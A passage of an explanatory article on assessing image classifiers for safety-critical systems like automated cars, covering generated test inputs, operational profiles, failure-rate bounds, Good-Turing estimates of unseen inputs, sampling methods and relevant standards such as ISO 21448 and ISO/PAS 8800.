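People confirmed about a third of the 1,104 reported failures. Stable Diffusion did far better than the other two generators on CIFAR-10 and produced the most confirmed failures on both ImageNet tasks, but it did worst on digits and house numbers. The VAE often failed at the start on complex pictures, and the classifier recognised only 14 of its 100 teddy bears. The best generator therefore depends on the task, and it is not always the newer model. Stable Diffusion is also slower, taking about 1.9 seconds to generate a CIFAR-10 image, while the other two took less than 3 milliseconds.

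These rates cannot be compared directly with Riccio and Tonella's, because Maryam and colleagues lowered the confirmed share by keeping disputed images in the totals, but house numbers were again the hardest case. No generator produced more than 15 confirmed failures from 100 starting points, although the search now kept its latent vectors within their usual range.

Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that a larger step size damages the images more. On CIFAR-10, for example, people judged about 60 per cent of Stable Diffusion's failures valid at the smaller step size and 62 per cent at the larger one. The search needed about 14 rounds with the larger steps, compared with 86 with the smaller ones. For the VAE on the same dataset, though, the valid share fell from 53 to 31 per cent with the larger steps, so the result may depend on how well the generator handles large changes.

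*Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (2025) compares four tools, including SINVAD, without using human judgement. It rates them by how many defects they find, how often they change the prediction, and how far their images move from the originals. A tool would not score worse on any of these measures for turning a 5 into a 1 and reporting a failure.

### Sharing the checking between people and software

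Human checking is slow, and a company may need to check thousands of images. Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, worked with a firm that detects defects in power-grid equipment. The firm had photographs from South Korea and wanted to know whether its model would work in Canadian weather. It used a diffusion model to add rain, fog or snow, each at three strengths, to copies of 847 photographs, producing 7,623 altered images.

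Two trained labellers looked for distortions and invented objects, and the firm's experts then checked whether any defect in the original was still there. A cracked insulator had to remain visibly cracked, and an intact one could not appear damaged. An image therefore had to keep its original label to count as valid, which Riccio and Tonella's study did not require. After Ghobari and colleagues removed images on which the labellers disagreed, only 54 per cent of the remaining 6,493 were valid. The rest would have been misleading tests, even though the firm had made them with a modern tool for a practical purpose.

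Ghobari and colleagues' program, HiL-TV, compares each altered image with its original on 13 measures, such as differences in texture, colour and the features extracted by a trained network. People first label a small share of the pairs, and a simple classifier learns from them which combinations of measures indicate a valid image. The classifier then labels the pairs it is confident about. A person labels some of the rest, the classifier trains again, and these steps repeat until every pair has a label.

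| Images | Share labelled by people | Correct labels overall |
|---|---|---|
| Power grid | 19.5% | 96% |
| Power grid | 43.0% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 48.8% | 96% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.1% | 99% |

HiL-TV was considerably more accurate than validators that rely on one measure, including the VAE's reconstruction error, with the same amount of human labelling. Using several measures raised average accuracy by about 15 per cent compared with using the reconstruction error alone, and asking people for labels in rounds added another 7.5 per cent.

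The overall figures slightly overstate the software's accuracy, because the experiment treated every human label as correct. If people labelled 19.5 per cent of the power-grid images and 4 per cent of all labels were wrong, the software was right on about 95 per cent of the images it labelled itself. For CIFAR-10, where people labelled 48.8 per cent, the equivalent figure is about 92 per cent. That is useful but less impressive, since labelling all of those CIFAR-10 images valid would have been right about 81 per cent of the time. The labour saved also varies greatly, and reaching 99 per cent overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 required people to label more than four-fifths of the images.

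HiL-TV compares each image with its original, so it can detect some lost labels that DAIV and SelfOracle would miss because they examine only the altered image. The comparison requires an original, so a tester can use HiL-TV on a road-sign photograph with added snow but not on a sign that a text-to-image model drew from a prompt. A person would still have to check what the generated sign shows.

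## How often an input occurs in use

Once people have confirmed that the classifier misreads a generated sign, the manufacturer still needs to know how often its cars will encounter such a sign. That frequency is part of the operational profile, the probability of each kind of input in use. The term comes from software engineering, where testers use these profiles to estimate how reliable a program will be after release.

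### Frequencies, limits and training data

An ODD doesn't specify how often each permitted condition occurs. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) notes that autonomous vehicles need probabilities within the ODD, not just a list of possible scenarios. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) builds an ODD by merging near-identical records of conditions and drawing a region around the result. A condition that occurred once therefore extends the region as much as one that occurred ten thousand times, which is sensible for setting limits but leaves out frequency.

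An input's closeness to the training data doesn't show how often it occurs in use either. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* that developers normally balance training sets across categories, because they want the model to do well on all of them and may not yet know how often each will occur in use. A balanced set might have 1,000 photographs of signs showing a speed limit of 50 and 1,000 of signs warning of falling rocks, although most cars pass far more of the speed limit signs. Developers may also add rare cases on purpose, such as snow-covered signs. A new image of a snow-covered sign would then be close to the training data, even if a typical car passes one only a few times a year.

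The mix of test images can change measured accuracy by several percentage points. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94 per cent accuracy, while one with 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86 per cent. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy on randomly chosen German cats and dogs would be 90.7 per cent.

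Both testers could have reached this figure by weighting their result for cats by 4/7 and their result for dogs by 3/7. The correction makes the estimate less precise, though. Because the first tester had only 100 dogs, their corrected figure has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for 1,000 pets chosen at random.

### The probability of misclassification per input

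Zhao and colleagues apply the same weighting to the whole input space. They divide it into cells, estimate how often the model fails in each cell and how often inputs fall there, and add up the products:

λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ,

where Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, λᵢ is the failure rate in that cell, and λ is the probability of misclassification per input.

The cells for a road-sign classifier could be weather conditions. The figures below are invented.

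| Condition | Share of inputs | Failure rate | Product | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry daylight | 0.900 | 0.001 | 0.00090 | 39% |
| Rain | 0.099 | 0.01 | 0.00099 | 43% |
| Night snow | 0.001 | 0.4 | 0.00040 | 17% |
| Total | 1 | | 0.00229 | |

On the road, the classifier misreads about one sign in 437. A test with equal numbers of images from the three conditions would give a failure rate of 13.7 per cent, with 97 per cent of the failures in snow. Developers who saw only that result would probably work on snow first. But removing every snow failure would cut failures on the road by only 17 per cent. Rain accounts for 43 per cent of them, so halving the rain failures would help more.

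This ranking assumes that all failures do equal harm. If a misreading in night snow does ten times as much harm as one in the other conditions, perhaps because the car is more likely to skid, snow accounts for 68 per cent of the expected harm. The manufacturer should then start with snow.

The type of error can also matter. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) uses separate probabilities for false positives and false negatives, which add up to the probability of failure per classification. For a traffic-light classifier, Zhao and colleagues would similarly separate reading a red light as green, which is dangerous, from errors that only affect performance.

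### How Zhao and colleagues fill in the cells

The cells in Zhao and colleagues' own method are much smaller than "rain" or "snow". They demonstrate it on a problem set by the company Siemens Mobility, in which a model sorts points on a square into classes:

1. Find the smallest distance between two data points with different labels, and make the cells slightly smaller. Here the distance was 0.004013, so they used cells with sides of 0.004, which gave a grid of 250 by 250.
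2. Estimate the probability of each cell with kernel density estimation, which places a small bump on every data point and adds the bumps together. This step assumes that the data are a random sample from actual use, but the points need no labels.
3. Give each cell the label of the data points inside it. If a cell is empty, run the model on random points from it and use the most common answer. If a cell contains points with different labels, set its failure rate to 1.
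4. Run the model on random points from each labelled cell and count the errors.
5. Add up the products, and combine the uncertainties of the estimates into an upper bound on λ.

They had to simplify the method for images, so they used a VAE to compress the MNIST digits to 8 coordinates and the CIFAR-10 photographs to 16, divided each latent space into cells, and examined only the most probable cells. They then measured how often small pixel changes around sample images caused errors. The table compares the ordinary test error with the average failure rate over cells, before and after weighting by the operational profile.

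| Data | Test error | Unweighted average | Weighted by profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points on a square | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Handwritten digits | 2.35% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

Weighting raised the estimate for the points because the model's errors lay near the class boundary, where the data were also dense. It cut the estimate for the digits by about two thirds, presumably because many of the failures were in less common cells. It made almost no difference on CIFAR-10.

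The image figures are hard to interpret as error rates in use because Zhao and colleagues assume that inputs spread evenly within each small region, and a camera doesn't add every small pattern of pixel noise with equal probability. The upper bound for the points is also uncertain. They report 0.4899 per cent, which fits their formula only if the numbers they list as variances are standard deviations. If the numbers are variances, the bound should be about 0.88 per cent.

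### Operational adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that a model gets wrong even though it differs only slightly from one the model gets right. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, call it operational if it also has a relatively high chance of occurring in future use. (They leave out deliberate attackers, whose choices are hard to describe with a probability distribution.) This condition is stricter than looking natural. A photograph of a 50 speed-limit sign half covered by a fallen branch can look natural but be so rare that fixing the model's error on it would hardly change the failure rate on the road.

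Their argument draws on a 1984 study of conventional software by Edward Adams at IBM, which found that about a third of the bugs in some systems were so rare that users would have needed 5,000 years of normal operation to reveal them. A team that spent its testing budget on such bugs could fix many of them without making the software noticeably more reliable.

Most tests drawn purely from the profile, however, will be easy inputs that the model gets right, so Zhao and colleagues propose starting from images that are both common in use and likely to cause errors. A search program then looks for natural-looking failures around each image, using the gradient of the model's loss (the direction in which its error grows fastest). The developers retrain the model on these failures, estimate λ again and repeat until λ is low enough. The 2021 paper is a research plan without experiments, and it sets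 no threshold for a "relatively high" chance. The definition also does not account for harm, so a team that followed it strictly could neglect the snow failures in the example above.

### Estimating accuracy from a few hundred labels

A carmaker can record huge numbers of images from its vehicles, but people have to label them before anyone can count the errors. With simple random sampling, every recorded image is equally likely to be selected, and the share of errors in the sample estimates the share in the whole log. This method is inefficient for a model that rarely makes errors because, at the failure rate of 0.00229 from the road-sign example, a random sample of 200 images has a 63 per cent chance of containing none.

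Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2024), in *DeepSample*, compare eight ways to choose the images. Several select suspicious images more often and then correct for having done so. The simplest version makes the chance of selection proportional to 1 minus the classifier's confidence, and estimates the failure rate as

θ̂ = (1 / nN) × Σ zᵢ / πᵢ,

where N is the number of images in the log, n is the number that people label, zᵢ is 1 if the model got image i wrong and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is the chance of selecting that image on each draw. An error on an image with ten times the average chance of selection counts as only a tenth of an error. On average over many samples, the estimate equals the true failure rate.

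A single estimate can still be far off if the model makes a confident mistake. Suppose a tester labels 200 images and finds an error on one that had a tenth of the average chance of selection. That error counts as ten errors, which adds 5 percentage points to the estimated failure rate.

Guerriero and colleagues tested the methods on nine classifiers, with 200 labels per sample and 30 repetitions. The table gives the average number of errors found when confidence guided the selection. The stratified method divides the images into ten groups by confidence and takes more from the larger and more varied groups. DeepEST, which the same researchers introduced in *Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021), uses the images already selected to choose the next ones.

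| Method | Digits | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | 14.6 | 57.3 | 78.0 |
| Stratified | 38.4 | 78.7 | 109.2 |
| Simple unequal | 69.8 | 106.9 | 143.6 |
| DeepEST | 80.5 | 108.7 | 136.4 |

Most methods estimated accuracy about equally well overall, but DeepEST and a two-stage form of unequal sampling did clearly worse. Simple unequal sampling was a good compromise, since it found almost five times as many errors among the digits as random sampling. This gain depended heavily on the signal used to guide the sampling. When Guerriero and colleagues replaced confidence with a measure of how unusual the network's internal responses were, simple unequal sampling found only about 25 errors among the digits. Shin and Kim also found that softmax scores were the better guide to errors.

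A later comparison seems to contradict these results, but it apparently omitted DeepEST's correction for deliberately selecting likely errors. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 selection methods in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*. In classification, random sampling gave the most accurate estimates, with an average error of 1.97 percentage points, compared with 22.68 for DeepEST. They calculated accuracy directly from the selected images, which underestimates a model's accuracy when the selection favors likely errors. The comparison is a useful warning against using raw accuracy on selected images, but not a fair test of DeepEST as an estimator.

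In Guerriero and colleagues' experiments on classifiers, the "operational" images were held-out images from the same public datasets as the training images. The results therefore show how well a sample represents the log it was drawn from. If a log was recorded only in summer, no sampling formula can correct for the missing seasons.

### Operating conditions as probabilities

If no suitable log exists, engineers can model the profile instead. Wiesbrock does this for automatic trains, starting with an ontology, a structured list of the things that can occur and their properties, such as types of track, signals, weather and vehicles on level crossings. Each combination of properties is a cell, and Wiesbrock assigns a probability to every cell.

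Many of these probabilities depend on one another, so nobody could enter them all by hand. Engineers instead give the overall probability of each option, such as strong or weak wind, and describe the dependencies with simple functions, such as one that makes low temperatures more likely in winter. An algorithm then calculates the remaining probabilities. Wiesbrock reports that, in earlier experiments, even rough models of this kind were significantly better than combinatorial testing, which covers combinations of conditions without regard to how often they occur.

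The model can also help to determine how many test images are necessary. For a small failure rate p, Wiesbrock gives

n ≥ (z / d)² × p,

where d is the acceptable margin of error and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. To estimate the road-sign failure rate of 0.00229 to within 0.0005, a tester would need about 35,000 labelled images drawn according to the profile.

An acceptable average can hide a group that the system serves badly. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a train is allowed to miss at most one in 100 million people on the tracks. The system misses one in 10 billion people with light skin but one in 50 million with dark skin. If the two groups are equally common, the average is almost exactly at the limit, although people with dark skin face twice the permitted risk. Wiesbrock would require the system to meet the limit for each group separately, with a test sample for each.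 The same approach would suit night snow, where a manufacturer may want to cap the failure rate however little snow contributes to the total.

### Measuring whether a test suite is representative

A tester who has both a profile and a set of test cases can measure how far apart they are. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, use the total variation distance,

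D = ½ Σ |sᵢ − tᵢ|,

where sᵢ is the share of test cases in category i and tᵢ is its share in actual use. The distance is 0 if the shares match and 1 if they do not overlap at all. For the equal-thirds test of the road-sign classifier, it is 0.57.

Because nobody knows the exact shares in use, they combine observed counts with a prior assumption and vary the assumption's weight, which gives a range instead of a single number. Their invented example has 32 categories, made from two options each for weather, road, time of day, traffic and speed. For a suite of 1,600 scenarios, they report a distance between 0.00114 and 0.00452 and conclude that the suite is highly representative.

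That conclusion is doubtful because they deliberately made difficult conditions more common in the suite, for example by giving adverse weather 1.4 times its normal weight. Based on the probabilities and weights they list, the suite is about 0.11 away from the distribution they assumed for actual use. The reported distances are much smaller and grow in proportion to the weight of the prior assumption. This would happen if they had used the suite's own counts as the observations from real use, which would mean comparing the suite largely with itself. The formula is sound, but the example gives little evidence of how it would perform with independent road data.

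In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) apply similar measures to 1.97 million rows of simulated aircraft encounters. The system's inputs are measurements such as altitude rather than images, but the statistical problem is the same. Coverage appears good by a simple measure, since the recorded relative altitudes spanned 93 per cent of the permitted range and fell into about 90 per cent of its 100 bins.

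But their distribution was very different from the target. Most of the recorded altitudes were within 500 feet of zero, while the target was spread much more widely, over 2,800 feet either way. Stefani and colleagues measured the mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ P log(P/Q), where P is the target share of each bin and Q is the observed share. The result was 1.04, and they treat anything above 0.5 as a failure. The same data scored 0.17 on a second measure, Cramér's V, which counts as "good". They also tried the standard chi-squared test, but with so many rows it rejected even data that matched the target almost perfectly.

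The choice of measure can thus decide whether a dataset passes. EASA asks for representative data but sets no numerical threshold. Stefani and colleagues lacked suitable flight records, so they chose the target distributions by expert judgement. The failed altitude test therefore shows that the data do not match the distribution the experts assumed, which may differ from that of real encounters.

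### Objections to the estimates

Nobody can estimate the profile of raw images directly. A small colour picture contains 12,288 numbers, and dividing the possible values of each into just two ranges would give 2 to the power of 12,288 cells. Zhao and colleagues could examine only some of the cells even in their compressed spaces. At the speeds they report, examining the 23,000 cells for CIFAR-10 one at a time would take about 43 hours. They suggest examining the cells that hold, for example, 99 per cent of the probability and assuming that the model always fails in the rest. The estimated failure rate would then be at least 1 per cent, more than four times the total in the road-sign example.

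Engineers can avoid much of this difficulty by counting how often conditions such as rain occur, instead of counting pixel patterns. Weather archives and traffic surveys can supply many of these frequencies. The share of signs that cars pass in rain doesn't depend on how a camera records brightness, so Le Lan and Dinh's objection to density doesn't apply to it. But the conditions are not independent. If snow is more common during long winter nights, multiplying the share of driving at night by the share in snow would underestimate the share in snow at night.

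The failure rate can also vary within a broad condition. Suppose nine tenths of the rain in the example is drizzle, with a failure rate of 0.002, and one tenth is heavy rain, with a failure rate of 0.082. The average for all rain is 0.01, but a tester who photographed signs only in drizzle would estimate 0.002, a fifth of the true rate. Wiesbrock recommends dividing cells until the failure rate is roughly the same throughout each one, but concedes that this is hardly possible to do systematically. Each division also leaves fewer labelled images per cell. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 cells, many of which may be empty.

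For empty cells, Zhao and colleagues treat the model's most common answer as correct, which is risky. If the model reads nearly every sign in a cell as 80 when the signs show 50, the procedure records a very low failure rate. They acknowledge that the method does not work where the model performs worse than random guessing, and suggest that people may have to label such regions.

The profile can also change after release. If the carmaker starts selling in northern Finland, where the share of night snow is 0.005 instead of 0.001 and the share of dry daylight is correspondingly smaller, the total failure rate rises from 0.0023 to 0.0039. Snow then causes about half of all failures, although the classifier hasn't changed. Zhao and colleagues propose updating the profile from the stream of images in use and running a program that detects sudden changes. This takes fairly little work because estimating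 the shares doesn't require correct labels for the signs, and the manufacturer can keep using the measured failure rates as long as the new images within each cell resemble the old ones. The manufacturer still has to find and test the kinds of input that no log contains.

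## Why unseen operational inputs matter for a safety case

No log contains every kind of scene that a manufacturer's cars will encounter. An unseen operational input is one that occurs in use but is not represented in the training or test data. Such inputs are a particular problem for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Hodge and colleagues add that the safety case must be approved before deployment and that the manufacturer must maintain it for as long as the system operates.

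### Three million signs without an error

Suppose testers pick n sign encounters at random from everything the cars' cameras film, and the classifier reads every sign correctly. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p for which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

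p ≈ 3/n.

If a classifier makes no errors in n encounters, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench to the bedside* (2004) recommends the exact formula for small medical trials where no patient has an adverse event. With 10,000 error-free encounters, the bound is about 3 in 10,000. Supporting a claim of at most one failure in a million takes about three million encounters without an error, or about 4.7 million if the classifier makes one error.

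Recording that many signs is fairly easy, since a thousand cars that each pass 100 signs a day would do it in a month. But labeling them all would take a person about 4,200 hours at five seconds per sign.

A bigger difficulty is that the bound assumes independent draws from the conditions in which customers will drive, an unchanged classifier and correct labels. If the thousand cars all drive in Bavaria in June, their three million encounters give no bound for Finland in January. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* gives an example in which an assessor doubts that the draws are independent. Worst-case confidence in the software first rises as failure-free results accumulate, but later falls towards zero. If conditions persist, long runs without failures can be quite likely even for unreliable software. For example, a classifier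 that fails in snow may make a million correct readings before it first snows. The more the assessor trusts that the draws are independent, the longer the results stay close to those of the simple model.

The same paper limits its results to the period between significant changes in the software or its environment. A manufacturer that retrains its classifier every three months would therefore have to start counting again after each retraining, or justify carrying over some of the earlier evidence.

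### The chance that the next scene is of a new kind

The second calculation estimates how much of operation the log has missed. A tester sorts the logged scenes into kinds, such as "50 sign, rain, night", and counts the kinds that appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is

chance that the next scene is of a new kind ≈ f₁ / n,

where f₁ is the number of kinds seen once and n is the number of scenes. If 37 kinds appear once among 10,000 scenes, the estimate is 0.37 per cent.

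This works because the scenes are independent draws from the same source, so each has the same chance of being the only one of its kind, a singleton. If the tester drew one more scene, making n + 1, that scene would be of a new kind exactly when it was a singleton among all n + 1. The chance of this is the expected number of singletons among the n + 1 scenes, divided by n + 1. The tester has only n scenes, so estimates the chance using the share of singletons among those.

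Counting frequencies alone would miss unseen inputs. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) explains that observed frequencies assign all the probability to the kinds already seen.

*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case average squared error of the estimate at about 0.61/n. For 10,000 scenes, that is an error of about 0.8 percentage points, twice the estimate. But the worst case arises when singletons make up a large part of the log, and with only 37 of them, the error is probably closer to 0.1 points.

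Like the 3/n bound, the estimate assumes that inputs are sampled independently from operation. If a car films one odd sign in 20 consecutive frames and the tester counts frames, that sign is no longer a singleton, so the estimate is too low.

The estimate also depends on how finely the tester divides the scenes. It is 100 per cent if every photograph counts as its own kind, and zero if "road sign" is the only kind. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, show this with data from wearable motion sensors. They extend the Good-Turing idea from kinds never seen to kinds seen fewer than a chosen number of times. Dividing 14 activities by the sensor's tilt gave them 44 kinds, and dividing further by intensity of movement gave 78. The share of poorly covered data rose each time, although the data stayed the same.

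They also report that about 95 per cent of both motion-sensor data and hospital admissions belonged to kinds seen fewer than five times. They take the match as evidence of a general pattern, but it is weak evidence because dividing the data into kinds differently would have changed either figure. The hospital data, for example, consisted of only 275 admissions sorted by detailed diagnosis code. They also used observed frequencies as probabilities, which gives kinds never seen a probability of zero, so the figures show only how thinly the known kinds were covered.

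For road signs, a sensible way to divide scenes into kinds would separate conditions that are likely to affect the classifier. Suppose the tester then estimates that 0.37 per cent of signs will appear in new kinds of scene. Even if the classifier reads 99 out of 100 of those signs correctly, it would make 37 errors per million signs on them alone. A claim of one error in a million would then be false, however well the classifier handles everything in the log.

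### Can generated images replace draws from operation?

A tester can generate a million near-distribution images without driving anywhere. The case against using them in place of draws from operation runs as follows:

1. Both calculations need samples from operation.
2. A generator fitted to collected data carries no information about how often uncollected things occur.
3. The generator's samples therefore cannot bound the risk from unseen inputs.

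Suppose one sign in 100,000 on European roads is a ban on electric scooters. A log of 10,000 scenes has a 90 per cent chance of containing none of these signs. If Europe had no such signs at all, the manufacturer could still collect the same log, train the same generator on it and get the same images. No calculation on those images could therefore establish whether the roads the cars will drive on have these signs.

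If the classifier classifies a million of the generated images correctly, the 3/n bound implies that its failure rate on further images from that generator is probably below 3 in a million. The manufacturer still has only the 10,000 logged scenes for estimating the failure rate on the road. If the classifier classified all of those correctly, the bound for the road is 300 in a million.

The Good-Turing estimate has the same limitation. *NOVA* (2026), a paper on the limits of discovery with AI, applies it to a generator's samples and defines the result as the chance that the generator's next sample would be new to the batch. A generator with mode collapse, which keeps producing the same few signs, would score close to zero, even though the road could still have many signs that it never produces.

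The premise about samples is too strict, though. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that tests chosen by category can also estimate reliability if the tester accounts for how often each category occurs and how often different situations occur within it. A manufacturer could measure the error rate on generated images of rain and weight it by the share of driving done in rain. This requires the classifier to fail on generated rain about as often as on real rain. It also covers only the categories on the tester's list, and the weights still have to come from real-world data rather than the generator.

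Earlier evidence can also reduce the number of draws needed. In one example from *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), a classical calculation required 275 million miles of driving without a death, which is the 3/n bound for a rate of about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. A conservative Bayesian method, which makes the most pessimistic assumptions compatible with the assessor's prior confidence in the vehicle, required 69 million.

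*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) adds that failure-free operation in simulation would strengthen such prior confidence. Synthetic tests can therefore shorten road testing, though 69 million miles is still a lot of driving. The assessor also needs a reason to believe that the simulation covers the conditions vehicles will meet on the road, which is the point in dispute.

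The premise about generators is also open to objection, because a generator can combine features that never appeared together in the log. For example, it might produce a sign in snow at night from photographs of signs at night and signs in snow. But the generated images cannot establish how often snow and darkness occur together, and recombination does not help with the scooter sign if its pictogram resembles nothing in the log.

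A generator pretrained on web images may well be able to draw the scooter sign even though the manufacturer never photographed one, so generated images could reveal something new. But the web contains the pictures that people chose to take and post, which are a poor guide to what a car passes. Once a tester writes prompts, the mix of images also depends on those prompts.

Experts can also specify rare events by hand, such as spray from a lorry covering a sign, and look up their frequency in traffic or weather statistics. The manufacturer can then generate images of the event, measure the error rate and include it in the total. This is the most convincing reply because it uses facts from outside the log. Each event the experts add makes the unseen part smaller, but they can't list events nobody has thought of, and they can't tell from the list how much is missing.

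Generated images can therefore contribute to an estimate, but only for kinds of input whose frequency is known from another source. For the remaining inputs, the manufacturer needs to sample from operation. It can then label those samples and use the 3/n bound, which covers unseen kinds of input without anyone having to name them.

### Finding a failure and estimating its rate

Synthetic tests can still find failures. If people read a generated sign as 50 and the classifier outputs 80, that one image proves that the classifier can misread a legible sign, and developers can start looking for the cause immediately. But correct readings of generated images, however many there are, don't establish how rarely the classifier fails on the road.

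Zhao and colleagues make the same distinction for whole vehicles. Debug testing is meant to find faults and usually ignores the operational profile, while acceptance testing measures whether the system is good enough and depends on the profile. Developers of automated cars mostly prefer tests built from difficult scenarios, because waiting to encounter them on the road takes too long. These tests don't give the probability of a crash per randomly chosen mile of driving, even if they cover every scenario on a list.

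Zhao and colleagues also found that neither difficult scenarios nor random driving is better for finding faults in every case. Random driving exposes the faults that customers would meet most often, and under some conditions it improves safety more for the same effort.

### Directing tests at what operation reveals

Testers can combine the strengths of both by using operational conditions to choose which inputs to generate. Zohdinasab (2024), in *Exposing and Explaining Misbehaviours of Deep Learning Systems*, describes DeepAtash, a tool for this purpose that addresses the "dev2op" shift, in which features rare or absent in the development data turn out to be common in operation. *Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy* (2023) reports preliminary results in which accuracy measured before release differed greatly from accuracy in operation after the mix of classes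 changed.

DeepAtash uses a feature map, a grid whose axes are properties people can understand. For handwritten digits, these include stroke brightness and slant. If digits with bold, strongly slanted strokes become common in operation, the tester selects the cell for such digits. The tool then alters existing digits the same way DeepJanus does. In the most effective version, the search favours digits that are close to the chosen cell, close to being misclassified and different from those already found.

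In one-hour runs on a digit classifier, DeepAtash found an average of 41 failures in or next to the chosen cell, including 16 inside it. DeepHyperion-CS, an earlier tool that explores the whole grid, averaged 17, with 1.4 inside the cell. Zohdinasab then retrained the classifier on half of the generated failures and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on that second half rose from 0 to at least 99 per cent, and accuracy on the original test set rose from 99.11 to about 99.23 per cent.

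The jump from 0 is less impressive than it looks. The tool keeps only images that the classifier gets wrong, so the starting figure had to be 0. The training and test images also came from the same searches, so some test images probably resembled training images.

Zohdinasab had no data from operation and chose the target cells from a map of earlier generated tests, including some cells that no earlier test had reached. The experiment shows that the tool can produce failures with requested features and that retraining fixes similar ones, but not that accuracy in operation improves. In real use, testers would have to learn what is common from their own observations.

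Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella (2024), in *Focused Test Generation for Autonomous Driving Systems*, later made the method practical for driving systems, where each test requires a slow simulation. They added a surrogate model, a fast program that predicts a simulation's outcome, so that the full simulator runs only the tests that seem likely to fail and to have the requested features. For a lane-keeping system, this produced on average up to 60 times as many targeted failures as the baseline, again without data from real roads.

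Real failure records are another starting point. Parashar and Fan (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, used crash reports that companies must file with the US road safety regulator. They started with 2,295 reports, removed those with redacted descriptions and kept only crashes in which both vehicles were going straight or turning, which left 235. They described each crash by road type, the two vehicles' movements and whether there were roadworks, which gave 25 permissible combinations.

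Only 14 of the 25 combinations appeared in the reports, and one of them, two vehicles going straight at an intersection without roadworks, accounted for 104 crashes. The other 11 recombine known features. The reports alone can't establish whether they are harmless, rare or merely unreported.

Parashar and Fan grouped the crashes into 20 clusters and used a language model to turn each into a simulated scenario. Of these scenarios, 17 fully matched the intended combination. The driving program they tested often hit traffic cones at roadworks but did better with larger obstacles. This useful finding came from a small number of tests based on real crashes.

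However, crash records do not include the occasions when nothing happened. Roadworks appear in 9 of the 235 crashes, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from that without knowing how often the vehicles passed roadworks. The selection also removed about 90 per cent of the reports, partly because the simulator could not easily reproduce them. In at least one cluster, the original description contained nothing relevant, and the language model invented a plausible crash.

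The tests also concerned driving decisions, and Parashar and Fan leave visual conditions to future work. A manufacturer could apply the idea to road signs by collecting cases where the classifier and the map disagree, then generating variations of the confirmed errors.

### What standards and law ask for

The international road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 covers dangers caused by malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. A classifier that runs exactly as built but misreads a sign has not malfunctioned in that sense. Another international road-vehicle standard, ISO 21448, covers this kind of danger, which it calls a functional insufficiency. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* notes that ISO 21448 calls for measures during design, testing and operation.

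ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers must reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and show that the risk from unknown ones is acceptably low. A generated image can help developers find a hazard they didn't know about. Showing that few unknown hazards remain is harder, and the two calculations apply to this task.

ISO/PAS 8800:2024 extends both standards to AI. According to Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, it lists nine properties that data should have, including completeness, independence of datasets and representativeness. Data are representative if their distribution corresponds to the intended environment and is free of bias. By that definition, a test set with equal numbers of images for rare and common conditions is not representative, though it may be useful for finding errors. The document also requires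 a well-defined coverage of the operating conditions, but leaves the boundaries between categories to other standards or to experts. A manufacturer could therefore lower its Good-Turing estimate by choosing broader categories, so an assessor should check how it chose them.

EASA's guidance for aviation also asks for representative data. Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires the training, validation and test data of high-risk systems to be relevant and sufficiently representative for their intended purpose. Article 10 does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own approval laws, but the European Commission must take its requirements into account when it writes new AI rules under those laws.

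In *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) argue that a statistically significant estimate of an AI system's behaviour can require an impractically large number of test samples. They propose building the safety case from a list of known weaknesses of AI, such as poor robustness or problems with synthetic data. For each weakness, experts set requirements that the system either meets or doesn't. Their example is a driverless regional train, for which robustness includes coping with fog and heavy rain.

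Such a list helps an assessor notice a missing argument. But meeting every requirement doesn't establish a failure rate, and the list can be incomplete, like the experts' list of rare events. Schnitzer and colleagues accept that users will have to add new concerns as they discover them.

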